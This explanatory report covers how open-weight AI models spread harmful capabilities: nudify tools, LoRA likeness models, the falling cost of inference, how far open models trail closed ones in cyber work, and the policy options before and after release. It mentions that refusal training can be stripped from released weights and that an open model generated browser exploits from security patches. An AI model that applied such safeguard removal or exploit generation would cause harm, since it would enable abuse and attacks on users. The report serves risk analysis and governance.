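DeepNude, a Windows and Linux program that made fake nudes from photos of women, appeared in June 2019. The free version watermarked its pictures, and the paid version cost $50. Its creator withdrew it within days, but it ran on users' own computers, so people who had already downloaded it kept working copies. Programmers then posted versions of the code online. In October 2020 the security firm Sensity reported that a Telegram bot, apparently built on one of these versions, had made fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

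DeepNude did only one thing, whereas DALL·E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, could draw almost anything from a written description. OpenAI kept the weights private, so it could filter requests and ban users. About four months later, in August, Stability AI published the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion. Users who ran it on their own computers could ignore any filter.

An open model can also be adapted, usually through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model's calculations. For example, if one part of a model is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, it contains a million numbers. Multiplying a 1,000 by 8 table by an 8 by 1,000 table gives a correction to the whole table, but the two smaller tables contain only 16,000 numbers. The add-on is therefore a small file that is easy to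 share and steers the original model towards a particular style, object or person. Making one takes a modest set of pictures and a good home computer.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the add-ons and other model variants made to reproduce real people. It found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. About 80% were LoRA add-ons. In a smaller set of 2,083 that the researchers labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

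The first of these variants appeared in November 2022, the month Civitai opened. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image model that was easy to adapt. By December 2024 users were uploading almost 2,400 variants a month.

Commercial nudify sites don't require customers to install anything. Most offer a few free pictures and then charge, sometimes as little as $1 an image, according to ISD. Researchers rarely know which model a site runs, but an open-weight model is the obvious choice for an operator that no mainstream AI company would knowingly serve.

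The pictures have also become harder to recognise. In December 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that American adults recognised pictures made by the first versions of Midjourney, an image generator, as AI-made in roughly 71% of cases. With models that came out in 2025 or later, they managed only 54%. Guessing would give 50%. (Epoch AI is a research group that measures AI progress.)

### How fast the cost of a task falls

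Other capabilities could spread in the same way if they became cheap to run and someone published a model that had them. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall each year.

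If the trend held, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year (100 ÷ 13) and $0.59 in two (100 ÷ 13²). Other estimates of how fast prices are falling give very different results.

| Basis of the projection | Yearly change | $100 task after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold fall | $7.70 | $0.59 |
| Price of a given benchmark performance (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold fall | $10 to $20 | $1 to $4 |
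| Listed price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | 40% fall | $60 | $36 |
| Better chips alone (Epoch AI) | 49% more performance per dollar | $67 | $45 |

The second row comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), the third from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), and the last from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Zhu matched listed prices for text and code models to their benchmark scores. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text.

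Much of the difference comes from which prices each study measured. Zhu estimated how prices moved across the whole market, as a statistics office would. An operator setting up a service would look for the cheapest model that is good enough, which is closer to what Roodman and Bye measured. But Zhu found that even the lowest prices in the data fell more slowly than 13-fold a year, and that prices for a given level of capability did not fall between January and July 2026.

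The 13-fold figure is an average, and the decline slows over time. Soon after a model first reaches a score, the cost of reaching it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is 4.7-fold. If the $100 task cost $0.59 after two years, a third year at the slower rate would bring it to about 13 cents, compared with 5 cents at a steady 13-fold rate.

Benchmarks also measure useful work imperfectly, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. A model that saw the test questions in training can score well without being equally good at other tasks. Zhu checked nine benchmarks for this problem and found patterns consistent with it in six. Real tasks also need retries and checking, and an agent may use far more tokens than a model answering an exam question. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but the data covered only 14 of the 87 models that mattered most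 for Epoch's estimate, so they can't refute that estimate.

Prices also depend on competition and on how much money AI companies are willing to lose. If investors stopped covering losses, prices could rise while the technology kept improving.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A low price alone doesn't allow others to host a model. In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, scoring 75% on a science test cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, belongs to OpenAI, which can monitor its customers and cut them off. Others can host the capability outside OpenAI's control only when an open-weight model matches Luna's performance.

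In its most recent overall estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its combined index of benchmarks, the gap was 8 points. The index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months, so closed models were probably improving unusually fast at the time.

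Estimates of the gap are mostly longer for cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

Even the longest of these lags is under a year. But the lag could change, because it depends on a few developers continuing to publish their best work. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If Beijing or the companies decided to keep the next generation private, the lag could grow quickly. AISI also did not think its results could predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and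 GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

The strongest open models are also too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2,800 gigabytes of memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 35 chips. Many small data centres could host it, but few individuals could. Smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card, and Epoch found in August 2025 that the best of these trailed the frontier by a year or less.

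Together, the estimates suggest that a data centre in almost any country could run a model with a given capability less than a year after the first closed model has it. Some hobbyists could do so a few months later.

### Which capabilities would spread like fake nudes

A nudify service needs a photograph, a model and very little else. Many other dangerous capabilities need something that doesn't come with the weights.

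| What it needs besides a model | Example | What still limits it after open release |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Fake nudes, scam messages, cloned voices | Laws against users, and takedowns |
| A great deal of inference | Thousands of agents searching software for flaws | Money and chips |
| Materials | A chemical or biological weapon | Controls on ingredients and equipment |
| Practical expertise | Laboratory work that people learn by doing | Training, except where a model can replace it |
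| Access | Getting into a well-defended network | The target's own security |

Only the first row closely resembles nudify services. An operator in that row has a moving cost (M) close to zero in the cost condition, because it can copy the same file to another host. In the last three rows, governments can still act on laboratories, suppliers and potential targets, whatever happens to the weights. Expertise is the least secure of these limits, because language models are good at explaining how to do things.

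Falling prices can move a capability from the second row towards the first. An Epoch report from October 2026 found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold each year, it would be about $77 after one year and $6 after two. Zhu could not establish a fall for complete tasks of this kind, so these figures are a rough upper bound on how fast the cost would fall.

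AISI's tests also show how much cheaper an open model can be. It compared pairs of models on tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures use list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other suppliers, so actual costs may differ. Its simulated networks also had no defenders responding to the attack, as real companies often do. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities.

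### What governments can do before release

Before release, a government can still influence one developer with a name and an address. Afterwards it faces everyone who has a copy.

The United States has set up testing before release, but not for this case. Under guidelines that the White House discussed with AI companies in August 2026, developers of the most cyber-capable closed American models would voluntarily submit them to the government before release. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that open models from American companies are exempt. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covers.

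The exemption seems backwards, since a company can withdraw a closed model after a mistake but not an open one. One argument for it is that closed models usually reach a capability first, so testing them gives the government several months to prepare defences before open models catch up. But nobody then checks the open model that millions of people will download. The EU's AI Act is stricter. It exempts open-source models from some requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

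A mandatory licence for publishing weights would face legal obstacles in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether a government could carry out a ban on open-weight models, and what a ban would mean for countries that want control over their own technology.

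A national rule also does little if a foreign developer publishes something equivalent. If six companies in different countries could release a dangerous model, and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six would hold back is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. An agreement between governments would have to raise each company's chance of holding back, and it would need to include China. Few countries have companies that can train such models, so this agreement is easier to imagine than one among all the places that could host a nudify site. But it would have to hold continuously, because a single release can't be undone.

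### What governments can do after release

Most people get open models from a few websites, so those sites can limit casual access. In the sample Hawkins and colleagues studied, nearly one in five image models on Civitai reproduced a real person, compared with about 4% on Hugging Face, whose rules forbid this without consent. The sites attract different users, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Civitai does police photorealistic images of minors and had no add-ons for making them, so a site can keep out material it tries to exclude.

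Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders and requiring proof of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded "Celebrity" models to Civitai, 1,397 had uploaded just one, so the other 1,407 accounted for about 33,000 models, or 96% of the total. A website could easily ban that many accounts, but this would not delete copies people already have, and some users moved their models to Hugging Face when Civitai banned the models in 2025.

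The law can also target people who alter a model. The EU's nudify ban already makes anyone who removes a model's protections liable for the result, and Shultz and colleagues want enforcement to cover misuse of open-weight models too.

Checks on large cloud customers help much less with hosting than with training. The American rule of November 2026 applies from about 760 H100 chips, and one copy of Kimi K3 needs roughly a twentieth of that. A provider could notice someone running thousands of agents at once, but not a service with a few hundred customers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Advanced chips are the obvious chokepoint, but restricting them limits how much someone can do with a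 model more than whether they can run it.

The remaining approach is to assume that everyone will soon have the capability and prepare for it. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses first, using the best closed systems. The Firefox result suggests shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users. Defences against fake nudes include fast removal and digital fingerprints that stop known images from spreading. Teaching people to spot fakes by eye is now close to useless, judging by Epoch's 54% figure.

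### The argument over open release

Supporters of open release have good evidence that it is useful. AISI, which also studies the risks, lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to its own work and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. Some safety research also requires the weights. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, says open models lower costs across many industries. Its members benefit from cheap models, but prices support the claim. According to Tunguz, an investor, the median open model near the frontier cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in July 2026, and the cheapest about 90% less. A customer running its own copy of an open model would also have kept service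 when Washington restricted Fable.

Hedlin also argues that if the United States does not develop safer open-weight models, it will leave the field to China. This assumes that users would keep the safety features. AISI found that someone with the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests, and refusals hardly affected its tests of recent open models. Developers could still make models safer by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which is harder for users to undo.

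Opponents of open release mainly point out that it is permanent. A developer that discovers a problem with a closed model can add a filter, ban a user or withdraw the model, but it can do none of these once it has released a model openly. The likeness models show that some users will adapt a general tool to abuse people on a large scale, even when most of its hosts object.

The same data also support the case against a ban. Only 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined by hand, and 29% of the Flux variants, were designed to depict real people. A ban would also have stopped most users, who were making something else.

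The hardest disagreement is over how much harm one more release adds. Image generation gives some reason to doubt the argument, made by supporters of open release, that withholding a model achieves nothing if a comparable open one already exists. Stable Diffusion had been freely available for two years when Flux came out, yet the number of likeness models still rose sharply that month. Civitai was already growing, so Flux may not explain the whole increase, but a better open model seems to have made the abuse more attractive.

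When no open model has a capability yet, a developer that withholds it mostly delays its spread. If a foreign rival is likely to publish an equivalent in four to seven months, the delay lasts about that long. For cyber capabilities, the delay is valuable because software companies can use it to fix flaws. It is much less valuable where no one has a defence to prepare, as with a fake nude made from a photo that is already online.
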